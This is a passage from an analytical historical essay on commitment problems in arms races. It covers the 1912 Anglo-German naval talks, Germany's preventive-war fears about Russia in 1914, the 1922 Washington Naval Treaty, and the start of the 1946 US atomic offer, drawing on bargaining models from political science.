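Germany could easily have broken a promise to build more slowly, since the Reichstag could speed up construction again as readily as it had in 1906 and 1908. But Britain could have accepted that risk, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, and Britain had the larger shipbuilding industry. Churchill told the Commons that Britain did not ordinarily begin its ships until Germany had begun the ones they were meant to counter. His adviser Lord Fisher, a retired admiral, recommended waiting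 until the rival ships were "started beyond recall" and then building better ones faster. If Germany had broken its word, Britain would have lost some money and time, but probably not its command of the sea. Relying on a promise about crews and readiness would have been more dangerous, because a navy can man an existing ship much faster than it can build a new one.

Germany also offered little. In his speech to Parliament on 18 March, recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, Churchill said that Britain would build 21 capital ships in six years if Germany kept to its existing naval law, and 27 if Germany added three. He estimated that three German ships cost between £6 million and £7 million. At that price, persuading Germany to drop all three would have saved Britain about £13 million over six years, excluding the cost of crews, but Tirpitz was not offering to drop them all.

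In exchange, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a war for control of Europe. If Germany defeated France, it could take the Channel ports, and with no strong army to its west it could spend much more on ships. Britain might then have been unable to outbuild it. Like the loss of territory such as the Sudetenland, British neutrality would therefore have made the next demand harder to resist. Britain would have given up something it could not get back for a delay in German shipbuilding that Germany could end at any time.

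The British refused neutrality because they saw it as too dangerous, and the danger came from a commitment problem. If Britain could have trusted a victorious Germany to leave it alone, standing aside would have been much less risky. None of the German drafts dealt with what Germany would do after winning, and it is hard to think of a clause that could have.

Germany had reason to doubt the British promise too. Haldane had just explained to Bethmann Hollweg why Britain could not tolerate a German army on the Channel, and that reason would still have applied after Britain signed a neutrality treaty. With France close to defeat, a British government would have been strongly tempted to decide that nobody had forced the war on Germany. The neutrality clause could still have been useful to Germany as soon as it was signed. Churchill thought that others would have taken it as the end of the Entente,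 Britain's understanding with France. Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, worried that even discussing such formulas might make France and Russia suspicious. While in Berlin, Haldane took care to brief the French ambassador.

Britain was also asking Germany to trust a stronger state, since the British memorandum required Germany to accept British naval superiority permanently. While Haldane was in Berlin, Churchill argued in a speech at Glasgow that this superiority threatened nobody, because the British navy could not menace "a single Continental hamlet". He called the German navy "more in the nature of a luxury", and the German press took great offence at the word. Churchill had a point about the British navy, since Britain's army was small and its fleet could not occupy Berlin. But the fleet could cut off Germany's trade, and 1914-1918-online notes that British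 planners were preparing a blockade and economic warfare for a war with Germany. Grey's promise not to attack without provocation was probably sincere, but Germany could not enforce it, just as Britain could not enforce a German promise about ships.

### Why the talks failed

The historian John Röhl thinks the two countries' aims were incompatible because Britain wanted to preserve the balance of power and Germany claimed the leadership of continental Europe. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, finds a similar conflict at sea, where British leaders wanted to be rid of the German naval threat and Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet. If this is right, no agreement on these subjects would have suited both sides, and a reliable means of enforcing promises would not have helped much. The exchange of formulas fits Röhl's view well, since negotiators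 on both sides tried several wordings and none could both free Germany from the danger of British intervention and leave Britain able to save France. By the summer of 1914, the same governments had nearly completed an agreement on colonies and the Baghdad railway, where the balance of power in Europe was not at stake.

Others put more weight on Tirpitz. Successive chancellors and most German diplomats wanted a naval agreement, but Tirpitz had what 1914-1918-online calls a "veto position". Adolf Wermuth, the treasury secretary, resigned in 1912 rather than accept more naval spending. Haldane returned to London worried that Tirpitz might soon replace Bethmann Hollweg as chancellor, in which case Bethmann Hollweg's assurances would be worth little. This reason to doubt Germany's promises was unrelated to its growing power. The civilians still had some influence, however. When the Kaiser declared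 in March that he would treat the transfer of British ships from the Mediterranean to the North Sea as a cause for war, Bethmann Hollweg offered to resign and the Kaiser backed down.

Tirpitz's influence explains why Germany offered to give up so few ships, but not why it insisted on British neutrality. Bethmann Hollweg himself pursued the neutrality pledge and rejected Grey's formula. Without Tirpitz, Germany might have offered to drop the whole new naval law, but Grey would probably still have refused to leave France to fight alone.

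Niall Ferguson blames British inflexibility. On his account, Bethmann Hollweg reasonably wanted something in return for accepting British superiority at sea, and Britain refused because it was strong enough to keep that superiority without his consent. The ship counts support him. Britain entered the war in 1914 with 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany with 26, a ratio that had barely changed since 1912. Bönker thinks the race was decided almost as soon as it began. But the British government did want a deal, because many Liberals preferred to spend the money on social reform, and Lloyd George called the arms competition "organised insanity". Britain's lead made it willing to concede less for a deal, and a promise of neutrality was far more than it would concede.

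Britain's naval lead may also explain why it did not start a preventive war. German officials feared that Britain would destroy their fleet in harbour, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. In the simple bargaining models, the declining state can only fight or wait, because it has no other way to stop the shift in power. Britain could stop the shift at sea by building more ships, which was much cheaper than a war.

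Misunderstanding made matters worse. Tirpitz left the Berlin meeting believing that Haldane wanted only a token concession, "more for the sake of form", and that Haldane himself had suggested delaying the ships. The historian Wolfgang Mommsen thinks Haldane should have objected on the spot. Because he did not, the Kaiser and Tirpitz thought they had offered enough, and in March the Kaiser complained that London had gone back on Haldane's "offer". By then, though, both governments had the competing formulas in writing and still disagreed.

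### The naval holiday

On the day that Bethmann Hollweg rejected Grey's formula, Churchill proposed a different approach in the House of Commons. Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany as long as Germany followed its existing law, and would lay down two ships for each one that Germany added. If Germany built fewer, Britain would too. For example, he expected Germany to start three capital ships in 1913, which would oblige Britain to start five. If Germany took a "holiday" that year and built none, Britain would not build its five either.

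Churchill said the plan needed no diplomatic negotiation, which was its main attraction. Neither country had to trust the other beyond the current year. Britain would act only after seeing what Germany did, so Germany could gain nothing by cheating and would lose little by going first. A pause of a year or two also did not require Germany to repeal its Navy Law.

Haldane's visit, rather than the holiday plan, led to one small reduction. Tirpitz dropped one of his three extra ships, a concession he said he had considered before Haldane asked for it, and Britain cut its six-year programme from 27 ships to 25. *The World Crisis, 1911-1915* describes the dropped German ship as a tangible result of the mission.

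German leaders disliked Churchill's proposed naval holiday. The Kaiser sent him a courteous message that such an arrangement "would only be possible between allies", and in private called his speech arrogant. Bethmann Hollweg, who disliked naval spending himself, thought Churchill a firebrand. They reasonably objected that if both sides stopped building, Britain would keep the lead that the Navy Laws were meant to reduce. The holiday removed one obstacle to an agreement by making restraint safe for Germany, but it gave Germany no reason to want an agreement.

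The scheme also had a loophole, because Churchill did not count ships provided by the British dominions towards Britain's total, and Canada was considering paying for some. When a newspaper suggested in June 1913 that Britain might build three ships of its own in place of the Canadian ones, the German government protested.

Churchill repeated the offer in March 1913, proposing that Britain drop four ships if Germany dropped or delayed two. Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag that he was waiting for formal proposals. Maurer shows that the German government meanwhile had its ambassador tell Grey in private that it did not welcome further public mention of the naval holiday. Churchill tried again at Manchester in October, estimating that the holiday would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. One German editor replied that Churchill should take a holiday from making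 speeches. Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee in February 1914 that he knew of the proposal only from the newspapers and that Germany would refuse it if it came officially.

Tirpitz did see the naval holiday as a political danger at home. The Social Democrats, who opposed a larger navy, had become the biggest party in the Reichstag in 1912, and in 1913 he complained that high taxes and the general wish for an understanding with England were preparing the way for Churchill's plan. A pause might also have put shipyard workers out of work. In Britain, the Conservatives ridiculed the idea, senior diplomats opposed negotiating it, and King George V agreed with the Kaiser that Churchill should drop it.

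Historians disagree about whether Churchill was sincere in proposing a naval holiday, a pause in building warships. Bönker dismisses the talk of naval holidays as propaganda, while Maurer regards it as a persistent and sincere attempt to end the race. Churchill's papers give some support to both views. In May 1914 he hoped to visit the German naval regatta at Kiel and talk to Tirpitz about the holiday, as well as a limit on the size of ships, a less threatening concentration of fleets in home waters, and mutual inspection of shipyards. He wrote to Grey and the prime minister that he did not expect agreement but wanted the proposals clearly understood in case circumstances changed. He also reminded them how much trouble he was having over naval spending, and a German refusal would have helped him with his party. Grey and the prime minister did not let him go. The main naval powers later adopted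 a pause at Washington in 1922.

The naval rivalry eased without a treaty. Churchill told Parliament in March 1913, according to The Spectator, that the two governments were in practical agreement about the relative size of their fleets for the next three or four years. They had made no bargain, and he called the agreement an "independent coincidence of opinion". Germany was struggling to raise money for ships, and fear of Russia was shifting its spending towards the army. Tirpitz thought that relations had improved because the Navy Law had settled the size of the German fleet. Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official who deeply distrusted Germany, took him to mean that the British were friendly because they were afraid.

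The German ambitions behind the naval race persisted. In February 1914 the Kaiser told Bethmann Hollweg that he wanted the whole subject of arms limitation "rolled up and put away for good", and that spring Tirpitz asked for another 150 to 200 million marks, which the chancellor managed to refuse. Britain had not changed its mind about neutrality either. When Germany invaded Belgium and France in August 1914, Britain went to war for much the same reasons Haldane had given Bethmann Hollweg at the embassy in Berlin.

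## Germany and Russia in July 1914

Germany was the rising state at sea, but its generals thought it was declining on land. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German frontier, and the generals expected to have little chance of beating it once this work was finished, in about 1917. Germany went to war in August 1914, and political scientists cite this more often than any other case as an example of a declining state that fought while it still could.

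The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary, its ally, against Serbia, which had Russia's support. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and two days later Russia ordered its whole army to mobilise. Germany demanded that Russia stop, then declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France, Russia's ally, on 3 August.

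### Russia's army programme and the German war plan

Tsar Nicholas II approved the four-year "Great Programme for Strengthening the Army" in October 1913. According to Sergeev's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014), the ministries then argued over it for more than half a year, and it became final only on 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination.

| | Before the programme | Planned |
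|---|---|---|
| Men conscripted each year | 450,000 | 585,000 |
| Peacetime strength of the army | 1,280,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Army corps in Europe | 27 | 33 |
| Guns in each corps | 96 | 108 |

The railways mattered at least as much as the number of soldiers. An army corps needed about 130 trains to reach the frontier. A single-track line could carry about 14 military trains a day and a double-track line about 32, so a second track cut the time to move a corps from nine days to four. In 1913 France agreed to lend Russia 500 million francs a year, on condition that within four years Russia built the lines its army needed.

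Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and could not defeat both at once, so it planned to send most of its army west, beat France quickly and then turn east. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Warfare 1914-1918 (Russian Empire)*, a central premise of this plan was that Russia would take six weeks to mobilise. Germany itself needed twelve days, and Russia was getting faster. German intelligence had estimated in 1906 that Russia would need thirty days, and Sergeev reports that the Russian General Staff's own figure fell from 16–18 days in 1911 to 13–15 in 1913.

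These figures overstate Russia's speed, since troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan took forty days to arrive. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Conditions of the Russian Railroads before the First World War*, Russia needed a month or more to mobilise and concentrate its army, at least twice as long as Germany and Austria-Hungary. But the German plan could fail if even part of the Russian army arrived while most German troops were still in France. Germany also had no alternative plan, because it had dropped the one for fighting mainly in the east.

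Russia invaded East Prussia fifteen days after mobilising, with more divisions than Germany had there, but the Germans still destroyed one of the two invading armies. The six-week premise had therefore already failed in 1914 without Germany losing the east. A larger Russian army in 1917 might have done better, but more men and more railways would not have fixed the incompetence that ruined the first offensive.

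### What German leaders said, and who wrote it down

On 8 December 1912 the Kaiser summoned his military chiefs to the palace in Berlin. He had just read Haldane's warning to the German ambassador in London that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, said, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." Tirpitz wanted to wait eighteen months for the navy. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents had more money for arms.

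These remarks come from Admiral Georg von Müller's diary, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The War Council (December 1912)*. Müller was at the meeting and wrote the entry the same day, so it is good evidence of what Moltke thought, but much weaker evidence that anyone decided on war. Bethmann Hollweg was not there, and Müller noted that the meeting produced almost no results and that Moltke, after saying war should come soon, did not propose an ultimatum to Russia or France.

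In the spring of 1914 Moltke took the argument to the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow. Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*, a popular history series, quotes him as saying there was "no alternative to waging a preventive war" while Germany could still more or less pass the test. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, reports the same advice but calls the war "pre-emptive", although no attack was imminent. Both versions seem to come from Jagow's later recollection. After the defeat, Jagow had good reason to remember that the soldiers had wanted war and that he had turned them down. But the remark is so close to what Moltke said in 1912 that Jagow probably did not invent it.

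The record of Bethmann Hollweg's views is the most quoted but also the least reliable. In a diary entry for early July, his assistant Kurt Riezler has him saying that the future belonged to Russia, which kept growing and lay on Germany like an ever heavier nightmare. According to 1914-1918-Online, the original entries for the July crisis have not survived, so the authenticity of these passages is open to dispute. Historians cannot check them against the chancellor's own papers, which no longer exist. Afflerbach calls Riezler's notes the only way into Bethmann Hollweg's thinking, and historians with views as different as Fritz Fischer's and Karl Dietrich Erdmann's have relied on them.

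Riezler is not the only source for the German fear of Russia. On 18 July Jagow wrote to the ambassador in London that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany by sheer numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shrink from a fight if one came. He wrote this during the crisis, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. His position was somewhere between Moltke's and a wish for peace.

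### The promise nobody asked for

Fearon suggests that Russia's leaders might have liked to commit to restraint in the Balkans so that Austria-Hungary, with its large Slav population, would not feel threatened. He thinks nobody proposed this because the commitment would plainly have been unenforceable once Russia was stronger.

A Russian promise to stop building railways would have been more useful to Germany, because track is slow to build and hard to hide, and because stopping would have reduced the power shift itself. But Russia had accepted French money on condition that it built the lines, and France wanted them so that Germany would have to keep more troops in the east. Reassuring Germany would therefore have meant weakening the alliance that protected Russia from Germany. Russia would presumably also have asked for something in return, since in 1913 Germany had begun the largest peacetime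 expansion in its army's history. A mutual limit on armies and railways was conceivable, but neither government seems to have explored one.

In July 1914 Germany's demands on Russia covered only its immediate conduct. Germany wanted Russia to stay out of the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and on 31 July it gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising. Russia could have met both demands and still have had 1.7 million men under arms in 1917.

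The commitment-problem theory can explain this silence, because a government has no reason to ask for a promise it would not believe. But the silence would also fit if German leaders wanted a war for other reasons, thought Russia would back down, or never considered the question. It would be much stronger evidence for the theory if someone in Berlin had written that a Russian pledge had been discussed and would be worthless. Governments of the time did pursue promises they had reason to doubt, as Britain and Germany had done for months in 1912. In talks at Potsdam in 1910, German diplomats had even sought a written assurance from Russia that it would not support a hostile British policy, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, avoided giving one.

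Russia's behaviour is harder to fit to the theory than Germany's. 1914-1918-Online's *Russian Empire* says that Russian leaders knew the time was wrong for a war because their programme would not produce results for several years. The bargaining models imply that they should have let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia and waited for 1917, but they mobilised. They may have thought that they would permanently lose their influence in the Balkans if they abandoned Serbia, in which case waiting had a disadvantage that the simple models leave out.

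### Chosen war or failed gamble

Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted a war to make their country a world power and used the July crisis to start one. Röhl emphasizes the meeting of December 1912, which he calls a dress rehearsal for 1914. He points out that Tirpitz wanted to wait until the Kiel Canal had been widened, and that the work was finished in the summer of 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland makes the purest case for preventive war. He argues that German leaders were not especially aggressive, but they expected Russia to overtake them, preferred a general war in 1914 to a later one, and worked to make Russia look like the attacker.

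In Fischer's account, Germany's government was bent on dominating Europe and would have fought even if it had trusted every Russian promise, so a commitment problem did not really cause the war. In Copeland's account, by contrast, Germany might have stayed at peace if something had reliably stopped Russia's growth.

There is good evidence that the German army, at least, saw the crisis as an opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912 (Lambi, *Epilogue*). German planners thought that the Russian army lacked confidence and that the change from two to three years of military service had weakened the French army. They also considered their own artillery superior. But the generals' wish for war cannot alone explain why it came in 1914, since the government had not gone to war over the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913.

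*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 1969) gives a more convincing account of the civilian leaders. Bethmann Hollweg feared Russia's growth and took what Jarausch calls a "calculated risk". He backed a local war in which Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia, and accepted the danger of a continental war, hoping to split Russia and France from Britain or from each other. Alliance politics mattered as much as Russian railways, because Austria-Hungary was Germany's only dependable ally among the great powers, and German leaders feared that it would decline further if it did nothing.

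Much of the escalation then came from miscalculation. Sazonov warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia would have made them whether or not it meant to fight. Bethmann Hollweg hid how firmly Germany stood behind Austria-Hungary to avoid looking like the aggressor, and therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Grey gave a strong warning only on 29 July. That night Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna by telegram to accept mediation. This fits poorly with Copeland's reading of the telegrams as an attempt to shift the blame to Russia.

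By late July, military leaders were worried about delays of even a few days. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum to the chancellor dated 29 July, Moltke (1914) described a conflict that threatened "to unleash a world war" and made a preemptive argument for mobilising before Russia got further ahead. Historians who stress shared responsibility, such as Christopher Clark, add that Russia mobilised before Germany did and that France encouraged Russia to stand firm.

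Fearon concludes that fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but he does not claim that this preventive motive produced the war. He notes that they seem at first to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria-Hungary's demands. The evidence supports Fearon's conclusion better than Copeland's.

### What a victory had to achieve

If Copeland is right that German leaders chose war to avoid decline, they must also have believed that fighting would help prevent it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that explanations based on commitment problems usually leave out how war would solve the problem. The standard models assume that it does, because the winner controls the stake for ever. But by their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended while both sides could still fight. If one state is still going to outgrow the other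 after such a peace, the original problem remains, and it is hard to see why they could not have made peace in spite of it before the war.

Their answer is a model in which a war consists of many battles, with a chance to negotiate before each. A state that attacks while its opponent stands down gains a large advantage, so peace requires each side to threaten enough further fighting to deter such an attack. Neither side believes a threat to fight to the end, because both would settle at the next opportunity. But as the war destroys resources, a surprise attack gains less, and eventually a believable threat of a few more battles is enough to deter it.

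In one example, two sides with 30 units of resources each dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle destroys 1 unit of each side's resources and carries an 18 percent chance that one side collapses. If they fight twelve battles and then divide the remaining 48 units equally, including the prize, each gets 24, though either could have kept 30 by giving up the prize at the start. The example explains less than it seems to, because the chance of getting through twelve battles without a collapse is only about 9 percent (0.82^12), so most such wars would still end with one side eliminated.

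Leventoğlu and Slantchev built their model around surprise attacks, though they think its lessons apply to other power shifts. The model is hard to apply to 1914 because a war that exhausted Germany and Russia equally would still have left Russia with the larger population and more room to grow. To end the threat, Germany had to take away much of what made Russia strong or break its alliance with France.

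Defeating France might have done the second, because it would have cut off the loans that paid for Russia's railways and freed Germany from a war on two fronts. Splitting the alliance through a crisis, as Bethmann Hollweg hoped to do, would have achieved something similar without a great war, which is a reason to take his gamble seriously as a response to decline. But German leaders had little reason to think that an ordinary defeat would keep Russia down. Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 and a revolution had followed, yet within a decade Russia was again the power German generals feared most. Moltke had also warned the Kaiser in 1905 that a future war would be long and would exhaust even the winner.

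In September 1914, Bethmann Hollweg's government drew up a list of war aims, which included pushing Russia back from the German frontier and ending its rule over non-Russian peoples. Fischer thought these aims predated the war, but his critics think the government improvised them after it had begun. If the critics are right, Germany went to war over Russia's growth without having worked out what peace terms would stop that growth.

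Germany did impose such a peace in March 1918, after more than three years of fighting and two revolutions in Russia. At Brest-Litovsk, the new Bolshevik government gave up Poland, Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic provinces. The treaty lasted eight months, until Germany lost the war in the west.

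## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting how many battleships and battle cruisers each could keep. The United States could have outbuilt any of the others, yet it proposed the limits and offered to scrap the most tonnage. Britain and Japan believed the offer and agreed to scrap ships of their own. The American proposal dealt only with the number of ships, whereas Britain and Germany, in their talks of 1912, had argued mostly about what each would do in a future war.

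### The fleet America was building

In 1916 Congress approved ten battleships and six battle cruisers. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world" (quoted in Maurer 2021, *David Lloyd George and the American Naval Challenge*). In 1919 he proposed more than 50 further first-line ships, according to a U.S. Navy history page. When the conference opened in November 1921, the United States had finished only one of the sixteen ships approved in 1916, but some of the others were 60 to 80 percent complete, as The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* reported.

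A New Zealand newspaper of the time, archived in Papers Past, forecast that by 1924 the United States would have eighteen capital ships of the generation that followed the Battle of Jutland, fought between Britain and Germany in 1916. Britain would have one, the battle cruiser *Hood*.

Britain still had the largest navy, but it was in debt from the war and did not want another naval race. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, feared that Britain would be drawn into one if the conference failed, according to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) quotes stronger statements. In a letter of July 1919, Wilson's adviser Edward House compared Anglo-American relations to those between England and Germany before the war. In 1927 a British official wrote that war with America would be futile but was not "unthinkable". That was five years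 after the treaty, so the remark is better evidence that some rivalry survived the treaty than that the treaty prevented a war. None of this evidence shows that the British government considered attacking the American fleet while Britain still had the advantage.

Japan was also building a new fleet and could afford it even less. Its finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister that November, wanted to spend the money on education and infrastructure. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, thought that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was "the essence of national defense" (The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*).

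### Hughes's opening offer

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised the delegates on the first day by naming the ships he wanted each navy to destroy. Earlier conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907, had agreed only that governments ought to study the limitation of arms. In his address, printed by Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, he argued that any rule for continuing the competition would fail, because each country's programme would lead to another's. He proposed that nobody start a new capital ship for at least ten years, and that the three largest navies scrap the following:

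| | New ships | Tons if completed | Older ships | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 228,000 | 846,000 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,000 | 583,000 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,000 | 10 | 160,000 | 449,000 |

Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not begun. The American share was 45 percent of the total and well over half of the new tonnage. It was also the most expensive, because the United States had already spent over $330 million on its fifteen new ships, while Britain had not laid the keels of its four.

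The treaty kept most of this plan. It eventually allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). The ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan was therefore 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty let Japan keep the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted scrapped, so the United States finished two more of its own and Britain could build two. From 1925, Britain and the United States would each have three post-Jutland capital ships, whereas the 1916 programme alone would have given the United States sixteen.

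### The ratio and the Pacific bases

Katō had come to Washington wanting 70 percent of the American tonnage, not 60. *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record by Pell, quotes minutes of a meeting on 2 December 1921 at which Katō explained his difficulty. He believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent, and the *Mutsu* had just gone into commission. To accept less, he needed something to justify it to the Japanese public. News of American fortifications in the Pacific always alarmed the Japanese, so he suggested that the United States stop adding to its bases at Guam, in the Philippines and in Hawaii. In return, Japan would leave some of its own islands unfortified.

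Hughes insisted on keeping Hawaii out of the freeze on fortifications but accepted the rest as part of the general settlement. Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians, in Hong Kong and Britain's other islands in the western Pacific, and in Japan's outlying islands, including Formosa. Singapore was just outside the area the article covered.

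The freeze on bases mattered at least as much as the ratio. A fleet that crosses an ocean to fight needs a base where it can refuel and make repairs. Without one, the larger American navy would have had trouble fighting near Japan, at least early in a war. The National Interest concludes that the bargain gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. An American critic had already called the bargain an "unprecedented naval victory" for Japan in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), and thought that the quarrel over 60 or 70 percent had distracted attention from that victory. The freeze gave Japan some protection from a stronger navy without requiring it to trust American intentions.

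### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux asks why rising states do not give up future strength more often. If D fears R's future strength, R could give up some of it now. In his model, the two states divide the disputed stake, as usual, but they also divide a stock of military resources that determines each side's chance of winning in the next period. He proves that they then never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

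In the earlier two-period example, D attacks because R's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.7, which makes waiting worth less to D than the 1.5 it can expect from a war today. If R destroys enough weapons that its chance rises only to 0.4, R must leave D with at least 0.5 tomorrow, because D could get that much by fighting then. D therefore gets at least 1.5 by waiting and has nothing to gain from a war today. R ends up with as much as 0.5, instead of the 0.3 it could expect if D attacked.

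R must still be unable to rebuild quickly, a condition the model omits because it ends after the second period. Chadefaux describes several other obstacles, most of which were smaller than usual in 1921.

Some kinds of power are hard to give up or divide. An army cannot hand over its experience, and a state's first nuclear weapon may change its position so much that no small concession could offset it. Battleships were easier to bargain over because navies could measure them in tons and scrap them one at a time. Software and know-how would be much harder to bargain over in a race over AI.

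A state may also need the source of its power for other purposes. China, for example, might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Chadefaux shows that Fearon's finding that bargaining over territory stays peaceful depends on both sides caring equally about the future. If R cares much less about the future than D does, R won't give up enough today to protect D's position tomorrow. With battleships, impatience probably had the opposite effect. They had no peacetime use and were expensive to build and run, so a government eager to save money immediately had an extra reason to scrap them.

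In Chadefaux's terms, Britain had bargained over ships but not over the economic growth that underlay American strength. The historian Adam Tooze estimates that American output overtook that of the whole British Empire in 1916, and the treaty let the United States keep its factories and shipyards. Britain was accepting equality at sea with a country that would probably go on outgrowing it.

Other rivals create a third difficulty, since R weakens itself against everyone when it disarms to reassure D. The United States would have been reluctant to cut its fleet to reassure Britain if Japan had kept building. Hughes avoided this by inviting all the main naval powers at once, which was possible because Germany had just lost its fleet. A separate treaty signed during the conference ended Britain's alliance with Japan, so the United States had less reason to plan for a war against both.

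### Why Britain and Japan could believe it

The United States would give up sixteen new capital ships under the treaty, so Britain and Japan only had to consider whether it would build them again. The treaty made this slow and expensive. Within six months of its coming into force, each navy had to make the condemned ships unfit for war by removing their guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and either their armour or their engines. Within eighteen months, it had to sink them, break them up or convert them to targets. The $330 million already spent on the American ships was gone whether or not they survived, but destroying them tied the hands of later governments, which would have had to pay a second time to get them back.

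No power had to disarm before the others. The American government waited until all five had ratified the treaty in August 1923 and sent out its scrapping orders as soon as the last representative had signed, according to a report in Utah Digital Newspapers.

The other powers would also have had time to respond to a breach. The treaty's tables allow three years between laying a battleship's keel and completing it. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement, when it laid the keel, and how large the ship would be. The treaty provided for no inspectors, so a government could lie, but it could not easily hide a ship of 35,000 tons for three years. The ship's exact size and armour were easier to conceal.

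The legal promise was weaker than the physical arrangements. A country at war could suspend most of its obligations if it thought its naval security was at stake, and any of the five could end the treaty for all of them after 1936 by giving two years' notice. But a government that used either provision would still have been short of ships for some time.

### What Congress might have done anyway

The United States may have given up a fleet that it was never going to finish. Voters had rejected Wilson's party in 1920, along with his plans for a larger navy, and the new president, Warren Harding, could win support by limiting arms. The evidence that the United States gave up only what it would not have built is strongest for the Pacific bases. Hughes accepted Katō's request partly because he believed that Congress would refuse to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. In 1936 an American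 admiral remarked that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them. Hughes had told Katō in 1921 that Americans would probably refuse to limit their right to fortify their own possessions, but negotiators have good reason to exaggerate how much they are conceding.

It is harder to say what would have happened to the ships without the treaty. Congress would almost certainly not have paid for all of Wilson's 1919 plan, but the law authorising the 1916 ships was still in force and some of them were mostly built. A Congress that wanted to save money might have cancelled the ships that were barely started and finished the rest. The treaty's effect on the American fleet was therefore probably smaller than the 618,000 tons in Hughes's offer, especially since the final terms let the United States finish two battleships and convert two unfinished battle cruisers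 into aircraft carriers.

However, Congress could not have made Britain and Japan scrap any ships by refusing to spend, and both countries would still have had to plan for a later Congress resuming construction. Their behaviour suggests that they took this possibility seriously. If Katō had been certain that the American programme would collapse without a treaty, he would have had little reason to accept 60 percent.

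Congress's reluctance to fund new battleships meant that the United States gave up less by signing the treaty, but it also made the American promise easier to believe. A president who wanted to break the treaty would first have had to persuade Congress to pay for the ships, and foreigners could follow that debate in the newspapers.

### Cruisers, London and Japan's departure

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships as well, but the conference could not agree on totals for them. Britain asked for a ban on submarines, which France opposed, and a later American proposal for lower submarine limits also failed, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard's *Great Powers (Submarine Tonnage)*. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to protect its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted to allow, according to the blog Naval Gazing (2018). France accepted the ratio for battleships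 but refused to apply it to cruisers or submarines. The treaty limited warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could build.

Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the restrictions. At London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and all five powers gave up their right to start replacement battleships before 1937.

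The London agreement was very unpopular with the Japanese navy. Right-wing politicians and officers thought the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, had betrayed the country by signing it, and a gunman shot him later that year. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Its delegates then demanded equality with Britain and the United States at a second London conference, and walked out on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders raised no alarm because they were convinced they could win any new arms race. The Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936, and Japan then built the *Yamato* class, the most powerful battleships in the world, while hiding their guns and armour from foreign intelligence.

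The United States had the greatest capacity to build beyond the treaty's limits, but Japan was the one that left. The Japanese navy thought the 60 percent ratio was an insult and that foreigners would respect only a larger fleet. Chadefaux warns that a bargain over power can fail when new leaders value weapons for their own sake, because no government can bind its successors. Takahashi was finance minister again by 1936 and said he would resist higher naval spending even if Japan was free of the treaty. Rebel soldiers broke into his house that February and killed him in his bed.

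## The American offer to give up the atomic bomb, 1946

In June 1946 the United States offered to get rid of its atomic bombs and hand its bomb factories to an international agency. No other country had a bomb, and the bargaining models imply that a promise of restraint is hardest to believe when the country making it has such a lead. In December, ten of the twelve members of the United Nations commission considering the plan voted for it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

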